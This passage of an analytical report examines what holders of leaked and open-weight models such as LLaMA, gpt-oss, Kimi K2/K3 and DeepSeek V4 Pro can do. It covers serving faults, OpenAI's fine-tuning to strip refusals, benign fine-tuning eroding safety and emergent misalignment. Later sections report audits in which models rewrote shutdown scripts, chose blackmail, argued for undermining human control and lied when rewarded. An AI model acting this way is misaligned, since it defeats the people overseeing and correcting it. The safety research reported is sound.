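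A developer known online as shawwn described the next few days in an interview for The Verge. The shared download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the pieces that had already arrived. They included the personal link Meta had sent the leaker, which still worked and was much faster. He could start experimenting within about 30 minutes, and he told everyone about the link. Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a hosting service with free downloads, and he assumed that thousands of people got LLaMA from there.

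gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported that by 4 March one user had loaded the smallest version of LLaMA into about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. The output was often poor, and many people on Twitter concluded that the model was bad, but shawwn blamed the sample code that Meta supplied. The settings in a program that runs a model determine how often it picks an unlikely next token and whether it avoids repetition. Meta's code did nothing to discourage repetition, so LLaMA kept repeating itself. After changing the settings, shawwn thought the output came close to that of GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's best-known models.

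He measured nothing, so this is only an enthusiast's impression. But it is an early example of people blaming the model for a fault in how they ran it, a mistake that later holders repeated. He called the right settings "specialized knowledge" that most users lacked.

Other people soon reduced the need for that knowledge. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that ran compressed versions of LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the 7-billion-parameter version that night and the 13-billion one the next morning. On 12 March someone ran LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny and very cheap computer, at about ten seconds per token, and a day later it was running on a phone.

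The leaked model also could only continue text, not hold a conversation, so a user who wanted to know about relativity had to type the beginning of an explanation and let LLaMA finish it. On 6 March shawwn guessed that within two years someone would give it the kind of training behind ChatGPT. A week later, on 13 March, Stanford researchers published Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used a simpler method than the one he had in mind, but Alpaca did much of what users wanted.

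These people had help that a thief might not have. Meta had published code for running LLaMA and a paper about the model, and thousands of hobbyists were working on the same files and sharing what they found.

### What people did with Llama models

On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak. In their letter for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), they warned of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. Meta had built so few safeguards into LLaMA that a criminal had little to remove. In the senators' example, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, but LLaMA wrote it.

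The senators could cite little actual harm from LLaMA by then. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford had taken Alpaca's public chatbot offline soon after release, partly because it gave incorrect and troubling answers.

Later cases are better documented and mostly involve Llama models that Meta released openly. The Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang (2024) found a paper by six Chinese researchers who had turned an early Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese army's leading research body. Reuters reports that they used Llama 2 13B, which anyone could download, but The Decoder names Llama-13B, which would be one of the leaked models. The team trained the model on 100,000 records of military conversations. Meta replied that the army had no permission to use its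 models. The paper is evidence that the researchers could adapt the model, but it does not establish that any military unit used it.

CopyCop, a Russian influence network, probably used such models regularly. The security company Recorded Future (2025) identified two versions of Llama-3-8b without safeguards that the network was likely using to write articles for its fake news sites. CopyCop ran the models itself, so no AI company could close its account. Recorded Future also found that the network's methods had improved only marginally. Producing propaganda articles requires little operating know-how, because an editor can throw away the bad ones.

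### How much memory a model needs

The network's choice of a small model also kept its hardware costs low. The weights of a model with *N* parameters, stored at *b* bits each, take up about *N* × *b* / 8 bytes of memory, since a byte is 8 bits. Llama-3-8b has 8 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each its weights take up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on most laptops.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Calculated size | Hardware that can run it |
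|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 4 | 3.5 GB | A laptop |
| LLaMA 13B | 13 billion | 4 | 6.5 GB | A laptop |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 4.25 | 62 GB | One data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 8 to 16 of the largest data-centre chips |

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula suggests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger model's file at 60.8 gibibytes, or about 65 GB. OpenAI stored about 114.7 billion of the weights at 4.25 bits each, which comes to 60.9 GB. If the remaining 2.1 billion take 16 bits each, they add 4.2 GB, which accounts for the difference. The file still fits on one chip. Training the model took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 240 years on a single chip, and anyone who has the weights benefits from all of that training.

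A model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs much more hardware. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least 18 chips with 80 GB of memory each, plus memory for the text the model is processing. The published file of Kimi K3, an open-weight model of this size released in July 2026, is 1.56 terabytes, according to the computing provider Spheron. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) lists the minimum hardware for running it as 8 of Nvidia's B300 chips or 16 of its B200s.

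One user reported on Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K2 that 16 older chips were enough to run it. The first serving program the user tried needed too much memory to be practical. A second worked after two small fixes and produced about 17 tokens a second for a single request, which is slow but usable. A company or a government can easily buy or rent such machines. For a small criminal group, the cost and the risk of attracting attention may be a bigger obstacle than the know-how.

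Holders without enough memory to run a model can store each weight in fewer bits, a step called quantization, but this sometimes ruins the model. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested all 305 suitable ready-made files in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Seven of them, or 2.3 percent, solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. All seven were heavily compressed versions of small models, and they produced useless text at normal speed without crashing or refusing.

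Patodiya rebuilt five of these files from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the files were not corrupted and their makers had followed the recipe correctly. For one model, using sample text to decide which rounding errors mattered most raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks, depending on the level of compression. Yet a smaller model from the same family worked well without that step. Someone who knew the recipe would still have had to test the models to find out which would fail.

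### Why gpt-oss got different scores from different hosts

Professional hosts make similar mistakes. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and within days many companies were selling access to it on their own machines. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, gave the model a well-known American mathematics exam 32 times at each of 11 hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported the median scores and followed up on the causes. The median was 28 correct answers out of 30 at the best hosts and 11 at the worst.

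| Host | First result | By 20 August 2025 | Cause of the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks and four others | 93.3% | 93.3% | |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | Not known |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | Not known, but fixed |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | Not known at the time |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | Old software ignored a setting |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed | Probably heavy compression |
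| Google Vertex | Not tested | 83.3% | Not known |

Microsoft had been running an old version of vLLM, a free serving program that many hosts use. Users of gpt-oss can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, which affects how long the model works on a problem before answering. The old version ignored this setting and always used medium. Microsoft fixed this within days of the test's publication, and may have learned of the problem from the test.

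CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models that are cheaper to run, so its low score was probably a deliberate trade-off rather than a mistake. Without it, the scores ranged from 80 to 93.3 percent, which is a better measure of how much quality competent companies lost by mistake.

OpenAI had expected hosts to have trouble running the models. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025), published on 11 August, explained to them what was unusual about the models. OpenAI had trained them on its own conversation format, and they gave worse answers if a host sent the input in any other format. The models can also use tools in the middle of their reasoning, so the host has to save the reasoning and send it back to the model with the tool's result. OpenAI had also stored the weights in a fairly new number format that existing programs could not always read. It published working code for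 others to copy and tests that any host could run. None of this is hard to follow once explained, but someone who had the weights and not the explanation might take a long time to find all three problems.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, later put science questions to several open models at many hosts and found that the choice of host affected scores more than any other part of how it accessed the models. One model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80 percent at some hosts and below 40 percent at others, according to The Decoder. Part of that gap reflects unreliable service rather than bad answers, because Epoch AI counted a request as wrong if it still failed after three retries. Some hosts returned empty replies, and some cut answers short. Requests that reached Amazon through the reseller OpenRouter lost their effort setting, which is much the same fault that Microsoft had fixed.

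Epoch AI also found that hosts served new models noticeably worse than established ones, but usually fixed the faults over time. A holder who uses a model in its first weeks will therefore probably get less out of it than one who waits.

A holder who wants to use a model as an agent must also choose the program that connects it to its tools. Changing that program moved one Kimi model's score on a software repair test by up to 15 percentage points.

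### Kimi K2: 1,286 tool calls against 218

The best-documented case of missing know-how concerns tool use. When an agent needs to search the web or run a program, the model writes a tool call, a short request in a fixed format that specifies the tool and what it should do. Other software reads the call and carries it out. If the format is wrong, that software either does nothing or does the wrong thing.

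The Chinese company Moonshot AI designed Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, for this kind of work. The company released it with the *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide*, which recommended 16 chips and gave example vLLM commands. Users still complained that tool calls worked much better on Moonshot's own service than elsewhere, so the company published a test of 4,000 requests, only some of which call for a tool.

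vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of trying to match Moonshot's results. On the company's service, the September 2025 version of K2 made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. On vLLM the same weights made 248 calls, of which 218 were valid. That is 17 percent of the developer's result, from someone who knew the field well and had the developer's instructions.

Most of the failures came from one missing marker. K2 was trained to expect a marker at the end of the input, signalling the start of its own turn. Moonshot's formatting code would add the marker if the serving program set an option for it. vLLM did set the option, but as a security precaution it only passes on options that the formatting code lists by name, and Moonshot's code accepted this one without listing it. vLLM therefore dropped the option without warning, and K2 carried on writing the user's side of the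 conversation instead of answering. The engineer found the fault by formatting the input separately and sending it straight to the model, after which most of the failures disappeared.

Another fault affected conversations that contained an empty message. vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure that Moonshot's code did not recognise. As a result, a bit of programming notation ended up in the model's input and disrupted its output.

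The remaining fault involved the identifiers K2 gives its tool calls, which follow a set pattern. If an earlier part of the conversation came from another system and used a different pattern, K2 tended to imitate it, and vLLM then discarded a call that was otherwise correct. Moonshot's customers never had this problem because the company's service renamed all the old identifiers before the model saw them. An outsider could have studied the weights for a long time without learning that this step existed. The engineer learned about it from Moonshot's staff.

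After Moonshot corrected its formatting code and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM, K2 made 1,325 tool calls on vLLM. The engineer's text gives 971 of these as valid, but the results table gives 1,007, as does Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company's published results from November 2025. By then, K2 decided when to use a tool as well on vLLM as on Moonshot's own service. Its decisions scored 84 percent for agreement with the official results, the same as the average score when Moonshot's service was compared with itself over repeated runs.

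But about a quarter of the calls were still invalid, and these failures compound when an agent has to make many calls in a row. If 76 percent of calls are valid and each is independent of the others, the chance that ten in a row are valid is 0.76^10, or about 6 percent. If 99 percent were valid, it would be about 90 percent. A well-designed agent can notice a failed call and try again, so the real difference is smaller, but repeated failures still waste time and money.

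Many of the invalid calls were for tools that the user had not made available. For instance, if a conversation had once included an image generator, K2 might still call it after it was removed from the list. Moonshot's service prevented this with a component called the Enforcer. As the model writes a tool call, the Enforcer blocks every token that could not be part of a permitted call. vLLM had no equivalent at the time, although Moonshot was helping to add one.

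The Enforcer mainly made K2 more reliable, but it also limited the model to the tools its operator had allowed. Without that limit, K2 might call a tool that the operator had withdrawn because it can delete files or spend money, and a carelessly written program might run the call. Moonshot's customers were protected without needing to know about the Enforcer, but people who downloaded the weights were not, and they could easily have assumed that the model would use only the allowed tools without it.

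### How Moonshot wrote its know-how down

Moonshot's results from 15 November 2025 show that some outside hosts had caught up about ten weeks after the September version of K2 was released. Four made only valid tool calls and agreed well enough with Moonshot's official service on when to call a tool. Others were still far behind. At Together, 72 percent of calls were valid. Groq's calls were all valid, but it called tools on noticeably different requests from Moonshot's service. Moonshot told hosts to update their software, rename old identifiers and force the model to keep to the required format, which is most of what it had been doing itself.

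Complaints continued with the next model, K2 Thinking. In many cases hosts or users had chosen the wrong settings for picking the next token, the same mistake that had made LLaMA look bad in 2023. Moonshot AI responded by making its own service enforce the right settings. It then published a larger set of tests alongside the later K2.6 and gave its reasons in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, arguing that users who could not tell a weak model from a badly run one would stop trusting open models.

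Moonshot chose six tests, each to expose particular faults. One checks that a host applies the right settings, and a host must pass it before taking the others. A five-minute test of reading text in images shows whether image input works at all. Long mathematics problems reveal memory faults and damage from compression that short questions would miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot published all of the tests except one on software engineering, which depends on a sandbox it did not release. It also began giving hosts early access to new models and repairing faults in the serving software directly. The company wrote that when weights are open, the knowledge to run them correctly must be open too.

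Lack of operating know-how was therefore a real but short-lived obstacle. A capable engineer lost more than four-fifths of K2's tool calls and needed the developer's help to recover them. Yet hardly any of the missing knowledge was tacit. The renaming step was ordinary code that Moonshot had not thought to mention, much as the laser builders Collins interviewed had overlooked a transformer. Once the company mentioned it, any programmer could copy it. The failures that users report with open models are mostly this ordinary. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of such reports, counted 51 faults in the code that converts text to and from tokens and 40 cases in which users had called the software incorrectly.

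Public serving software also preserves much of what its developers learn from one model for use with the next. vLLM supported Kimi K3 on the day of the model's release in July 2026. By then, vLLM could force tool calls into the right format, although its developers still advised users to check them. Moonshot had given the developers a head start by telling them how the model worked before it published the weights.

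A thief would benefit from all the general improvements to this software but not from that kind of cooperation, and would have few ways to notice a fault. The engineer knew that 218 was a bad result only because Moonshot had published 1,286. Checking a host has since become cheap. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit of 96 hosted copies of open models that cost $7.20 in total. But the audit compares a copy's answers with a known profile of the model or with other hosts' copies, and a thief would have neither for an unreleased model. The thief could still give the model ordinary exams and look for obvious nonsense, which would catch a fault as bad as K2's missing marker. A loss of ten or fifteen percentage points would be much harder to spot, though it would also matter less for many purposes.

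## Safety training in other hands: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Anyone who gets a model running properly also gets whatever safety training its developer put into the weights. In gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025, that training worked well against ordinary misuse. OpenAI tested the model with known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. According to OpenAI's model card, the model responded safely in 97.9 to 99.3 percent of cases, depending on the type of request. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini did about as well.

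The model was less reliable than o4-mini at following an operator's standing instructions, which normally take priority over anything a user types. When test users tried to override such instructions, gpt-oss kept to them 78 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI told businesses that they might need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products. OpenAI's research had also found that a model trained to keep bad thoughts out of its visible reasoning may learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. It did not train gpt-oss in that way, so holders can monitor the model's reasoning for signs of trouble.

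These scores apply only to the weights as OpenAI released them. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that people can remove such safeguards quickly and cheaply.

### How OpenAI tested the worst case

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that a determined attacker would change the model first. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they tried to make the most dangerous version of it they could.

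OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, access to specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so it would benefit from having the weights. OpenAI acted as the attacker, using its own most effective training methods. Few holders of the weights could match those methods, so the test probably overstates what most of them could do.

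The team first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model still did well on general tests, such as difficult science questions. A criminal gang with enough skill could therefore remove the refusals and keep the model's abilities. But these tests of knowledge and problem-solving did not measure whether the altered model would still be honest with its operator.

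The team then trained separate copies further in biology and in cybersecurity, and gave them tools such as a web browser. They wanted to see if either copy would reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy labels High. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The team did not try to make gpt-oss better at AI research, because they thought it was far below High in that area and that a little more training would not change this.

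### Biology: close to o3, but worse than experts at the bench problems

OpenAI compared the biology version with a version of o3 that also did not refuse. At the time, o3 was one of OpenAI's best closed models, and OpenAI had already judged it to be below the High level. In the table, a strong expert is one who did better than about 80% of the experts tested.

| What the test measured | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
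|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Better | Worse |
| Tacit knowledge, by multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | In between | About one point apart |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Worse | Worse |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Worse | Worse |

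As released, gpt-oss scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give any. A developer that tested only the released version would have seen no sign of danger on the test where the altered version beat the experts.

Sources differ slightly on the tacit-knowledge result. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, o3, and OpenAI's model card also ranks o3 higher. In the text of their paper, Wallace and colleagues instead put the altered gpt-oss one point ahead. The margins of error on some of these tests were several points wide, so the two models were about equal.

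This test is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than its name suggests, because a multiple-choice question can only cover what someone has already put into words. A good score is some evidence that a model could pass on know-how that experts seldom publish, but much weaker evidence about manual skill.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the web browser. The extra biology training contributed less, and it required data that a novice would have struggled to put together. Someone with much less know-how than OpenAI could probably have achieved most of the gain.

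### Cybersecurity: little to gain from removing refusals

OpenAI trained the cybersecurity copy on 264 hacking puzzles, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. It then did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and left it three percentage points behind o3. OpenAI also tested whether the models could carry out an attack from start to finish on five simulated computer networks, and no model succeeded without help.

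Removing the refusals could not help here because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The browser also made little difference, since the model did not try to use it in 74 percent of attempts and found something useful in only 4 percent. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising ideas too early, problems that had little to do with hacking.

A patient attacker could make up for some of this by letting the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. Someone searching a copy of a program on their own machine might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

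The team acknowledged that better tools or more varied training data might have produced a stronger attacker. The results are also out of date for newer models. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. If open-weight models catch up, people who obtain them will start with a much more capable model than gpt-oss.

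### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked two organisations and one independent researcher, Daniel Kang, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The review by METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, deliberately covered only how OpenAI ran the tests, not whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days.

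The review still improved the tests. OpenAI corrected one that had overestimated the models' ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and added training data aimed at that skill. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

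The case for releasing gpt-oss relied on the comparison with o3. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures. If OpenAI had set the threshold a little lower, o3 might have counted as High, and the fact that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 would have been less reassuring. OpenAI replied that it decides by weighing test results together with the likely threats and the available safeguards, an approach that may be sensible but that outsiders cannot check.

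METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its text to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between an early draft and the published paper. METR did so but said its conclusions had not changed.

METR also noted that the test left out one kind of holder. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights. A malicious group could then download that version and benefit from expertise and money it did not have itself.

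### Why OpenAI released the weights

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither altered version had reached the High level. The company also argued that gpt-oss would add little to what was already available. On most biology tests, at least one of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came close to gpt-oss. OpenAI had not given those models the further training it gave gpt-oss, so the company probably underestimated how dangerous someone with their weights could make them.

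Wallace and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in comparing a model only with its rivals. Each release might be barely more dangerous than the last, but a series of them could still put a highly dangerous model in everyone's hands. A developer therefore also has to assess how dangerous the model is in itself. The researchers expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. The test that cleared gpt-oss would count against releasing such a model.

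### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

OpenAI's team removed the refusals on purpose, but a holder can also weaken them by accident while fine-tuning the model for another purpose. Fine-tuning rewards a model only for doing better on the new examples. If a law firm trains a model on its contracts and letters, none of the examples contains a harmful request or a refusal, so nothing in the training penalises a change that improves the drafting but weakens the refusals.

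A model that refuses less after fine-tuning may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment on 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers could still detect this distinction in the models' internal activity after harmless fine-tuning, even in models that had become less likely to refuse. Some kinds of fine-tuning weakened refusals and others did not, so a holder of the weights cannot assume either result.

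Researchers disagree about why harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. Some blame a few unusual training examples that pull the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety. Others blame training settings that change the weights too aggressively. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that makes a model refuse once it has recognized a harmful request. That would also explain why people can restore lost refusals, since the model would still have most of what it needs to refuse.

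The firm could check for this kind of damage by sending the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing the share that get unsafe answers. This is simple in principle, but the firm would have to know that teaching a model to write letters can affect its safety.

Training on harmless text can also undo more elaborate protections. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models of 6.9 billion parameters that had learned about hazardous biology and added a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of the subject. They then trained the models further on unrelated text from Wikipedia. The safeguard soon stopped working, and the models could answer questions about hazardous biology again.

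### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can also introduce bad behaviour that the holder didn't intend. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly across a wide range of unrelated questions. A standard example is a model trained to write insecure code, which then also behaves badly in ordinary conversation.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, so a model may answer one question badly and another well. They tried different training schedules to find a model that learned one narrow task without the side effects. They found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

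The researchers found that the narrow training changed the models' internal activity on unrelated questions in much the same way as on the training examples, which may explain why the effect spreads. They could also use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward. So the result depends on the model as well as the new data, and two holders who train different models on the same data may get different problems.

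A criminal gang that trains a model to deceive victims might find that the model also deceives the gang. Nobody has shown that this happens reliably, and the gang might not care as long as the fraud worked. But it cannot assume that a model trained to harm others will not harm the gang too. Because the effect is uneven, a few test conversations could easily miss it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

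Safeguards added after training are fragile partly because the knowledge they suppress is still in the weights. The strongest countermeasure so far is to keep a model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the full collection of text, and for the others they first removed documents that might teach hazardous biology.

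Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A more selective version passed the suspicious documents from the final stage to a small AI model, which checked whether each was really about the subject. This version removed only 4.96 percent of the documents in that stage. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training.

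The researchers then gave the models fairly harmless questions about biology related to biological weapons. They first had to fix the test, because anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. On a stricter version that did not show the models the alternative answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

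To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the team trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models also still lacked this knowledge after the harmless training on Wikipedia text.

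The UK AI Security Institute ranks this kind of filtering among the most important protections for open-weight models. Some of its staff took part in the study, so the ranking is not independent support. But the institute also cites work at Anthropic, which found that filtering reduced harmful capabilities and preserved useful ones.

The researchers did not think the protection was enough. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05 percent of the models' original training data, and an attacker who could run 10,000 training steps could probably run more. Good training data might be harder to get. The study's dataset and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous dataset might require rare expertise. Nobody yet knows how much of that data an attacker would need.

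Filtered models could still use hazardous information to answer questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself if they were public. Adding the scrambling safeguard to a filtered model helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied text. The researchers also taught models false information about the subject, but this worked no better than filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

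These were small models, and the researchers had not trained them to hold conversations or act as agents. Larger models might work out missing facts from the remaining text. gpt-oss is another reason for caution. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text in several biology collections, yet gpt-oss knew about as much biology as o4-mini, which had not had its biology text cut in this way. The most likely explanation is that halving a collection still leaves plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject entirely. OpenAI has not published enough detail to settle this. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results may depend heavily on how a developer filters the data.

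Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work for detailed scientific knowledge, which a model can learn only from a fairly small set of documents. It has worked poorly against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often need the same knowledge, so removing it could make the model less useful for honest work.

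Only the developer can filter the training data, and it has to do so before training begins. Someone who stole a well-filtered model would get less help from it with biological weapons, but would be no better able to keep the model honest or stop it from misusing its tools.

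## The same weights under different controls: Kimi K3 and DeepSeek

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that, in relevant cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote scripts meant to shut it down 40 percent of the time without outside protections and 12 percent of the time with them. An audit of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI released in July 2026, found even larger differences on some measures. Anyone who runs these models on their own machines gets the less protected version unless they add controls themselves. It is less clear how much of each difference the controls caused, and whether they prevented bad behaviour or only hid it from testers.

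### How well K3 attacked a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their first results on K3 on 23 July, four days before its weights were released. K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two of them. One used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In the other, K3 was given 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and had to turn each into a working attack.

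| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Overall score on the browser flaws | 32% | 76% |
| Browser flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The American average of 76 percent comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average and had been the open-weight model most capable of hacking. The UK institute had also just reported that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones in cybersecurity during 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

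The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the most those models could do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work. A criminal with only customer access might therefore get more help from K3 than from a more capable American model that blocks the request. But a thief would not face the American models' system-level safeguards, so 28.5 steps is the better guide to what stolen American weights could do.

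K3's single completed attack could also matter more than its average suggests, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of that 10 percent. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had included a route through it. On a real network, the early failures might warn the owner. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

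A skilled holder might get further than the evaluators did by improving the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and controls what it does next. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that cheaper open models with sophisticated harnesses can match the leading ones. K3's score of 0 out of 41 leaves a wide gap for a harness to close, but the argument is a reason to treat 17 steps as a minimum. The essay also points out that a model's controls are in the harness, so a holder who writes a new one decides both how capable and how restrained the agent will be.

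### The Anzen audit changed three things at once

The two governments mainly measured ability. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) measured how well K3 behaved, using the same tests on two set-ups. One was Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter active and reasoning on. The other was a copy of the official weights hosted by the company Together, with no filter and reasoning off.

| What Agarwal measured | Moonshot's service | Together |
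|---|---|---|
| Chose blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the grader |
| Argued for undermining human control | 7% | 95% |
| Honesty score when the prompt rewarded lying | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |

These gaps are too large to be explained by chance. Agarwal ran the blackmail scenario 100 times on each set-up, which puts the true rate between about 1 and 10 percent on Moonshot's service and between about 14 and 31 percent at Together, using the lower figure. Agarwal attributes the blackmail and honesty results to the reasoning, but this design cannot establish that because the filter, the reasoning and the host all changed together. The most useful missing test is of the official weights with reasoning on and no filter. Most holders would probably run K3 that way, since reasoning usually improves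 a model's answers.

Moonshot's filter could have produced some of these results without any change in K3. The filter returned empty answers to 93.1 percent of a set of harmless biology questions. A grader will count an empty answer as good behaviour because it contains no harmful argument. If K3 argued for undermining human control in 95 percent of cases and the filter emptied 93.1 percent of its answers, the measured rate would be 0.95 × 0.069, or 6.6 percent, almost exactly what Agarwal found. Agarwal does not report how many of the persuasion requests came back empty, so the match may be a coincidence.

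The filter is a less likely explanation for the blackmail result. Agarwal read 100 of K3's responses, apparently from Moonshot's service, and K3 had written in every one that the scenario was a test, so the filter had not blocked those requests, although it could still have removed the final answers. Recognising the test doesn't explain the gap either, because K3 also recognised it in 91 percent of the blackmail runs at Together and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of them. The reasoning may have made K3 behave better, as Agarwal thinks.

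The audit has other weaknesses. Each test was a single exchange without tools, so K3 could only describe what it would do. The appendix presents 22 and 26 percent as the results for the two set-ups, but the main text presents them as two graders' results for the same set-up. The limitations section is empty. Agarwal published logs of the runs, however, so other researchers can check much of the work.

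The refusal figures are more encouraging for an honest holder. Moonshot's filter raised refusals of unsafe requests by 11.5 percentage points, but raised refusals of harmless ones by 66 points. Without the filter, K3 still refused most unsafe requests and rarely refused harmless ones. Much of its tendency to refuse unsafe requests must therefore be in the weights, so anyone who downloads K3 gets it. That tendency is inconsistent, though, since it didn't stop K3 from trying to hack in the governments' tests.

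### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the off switch

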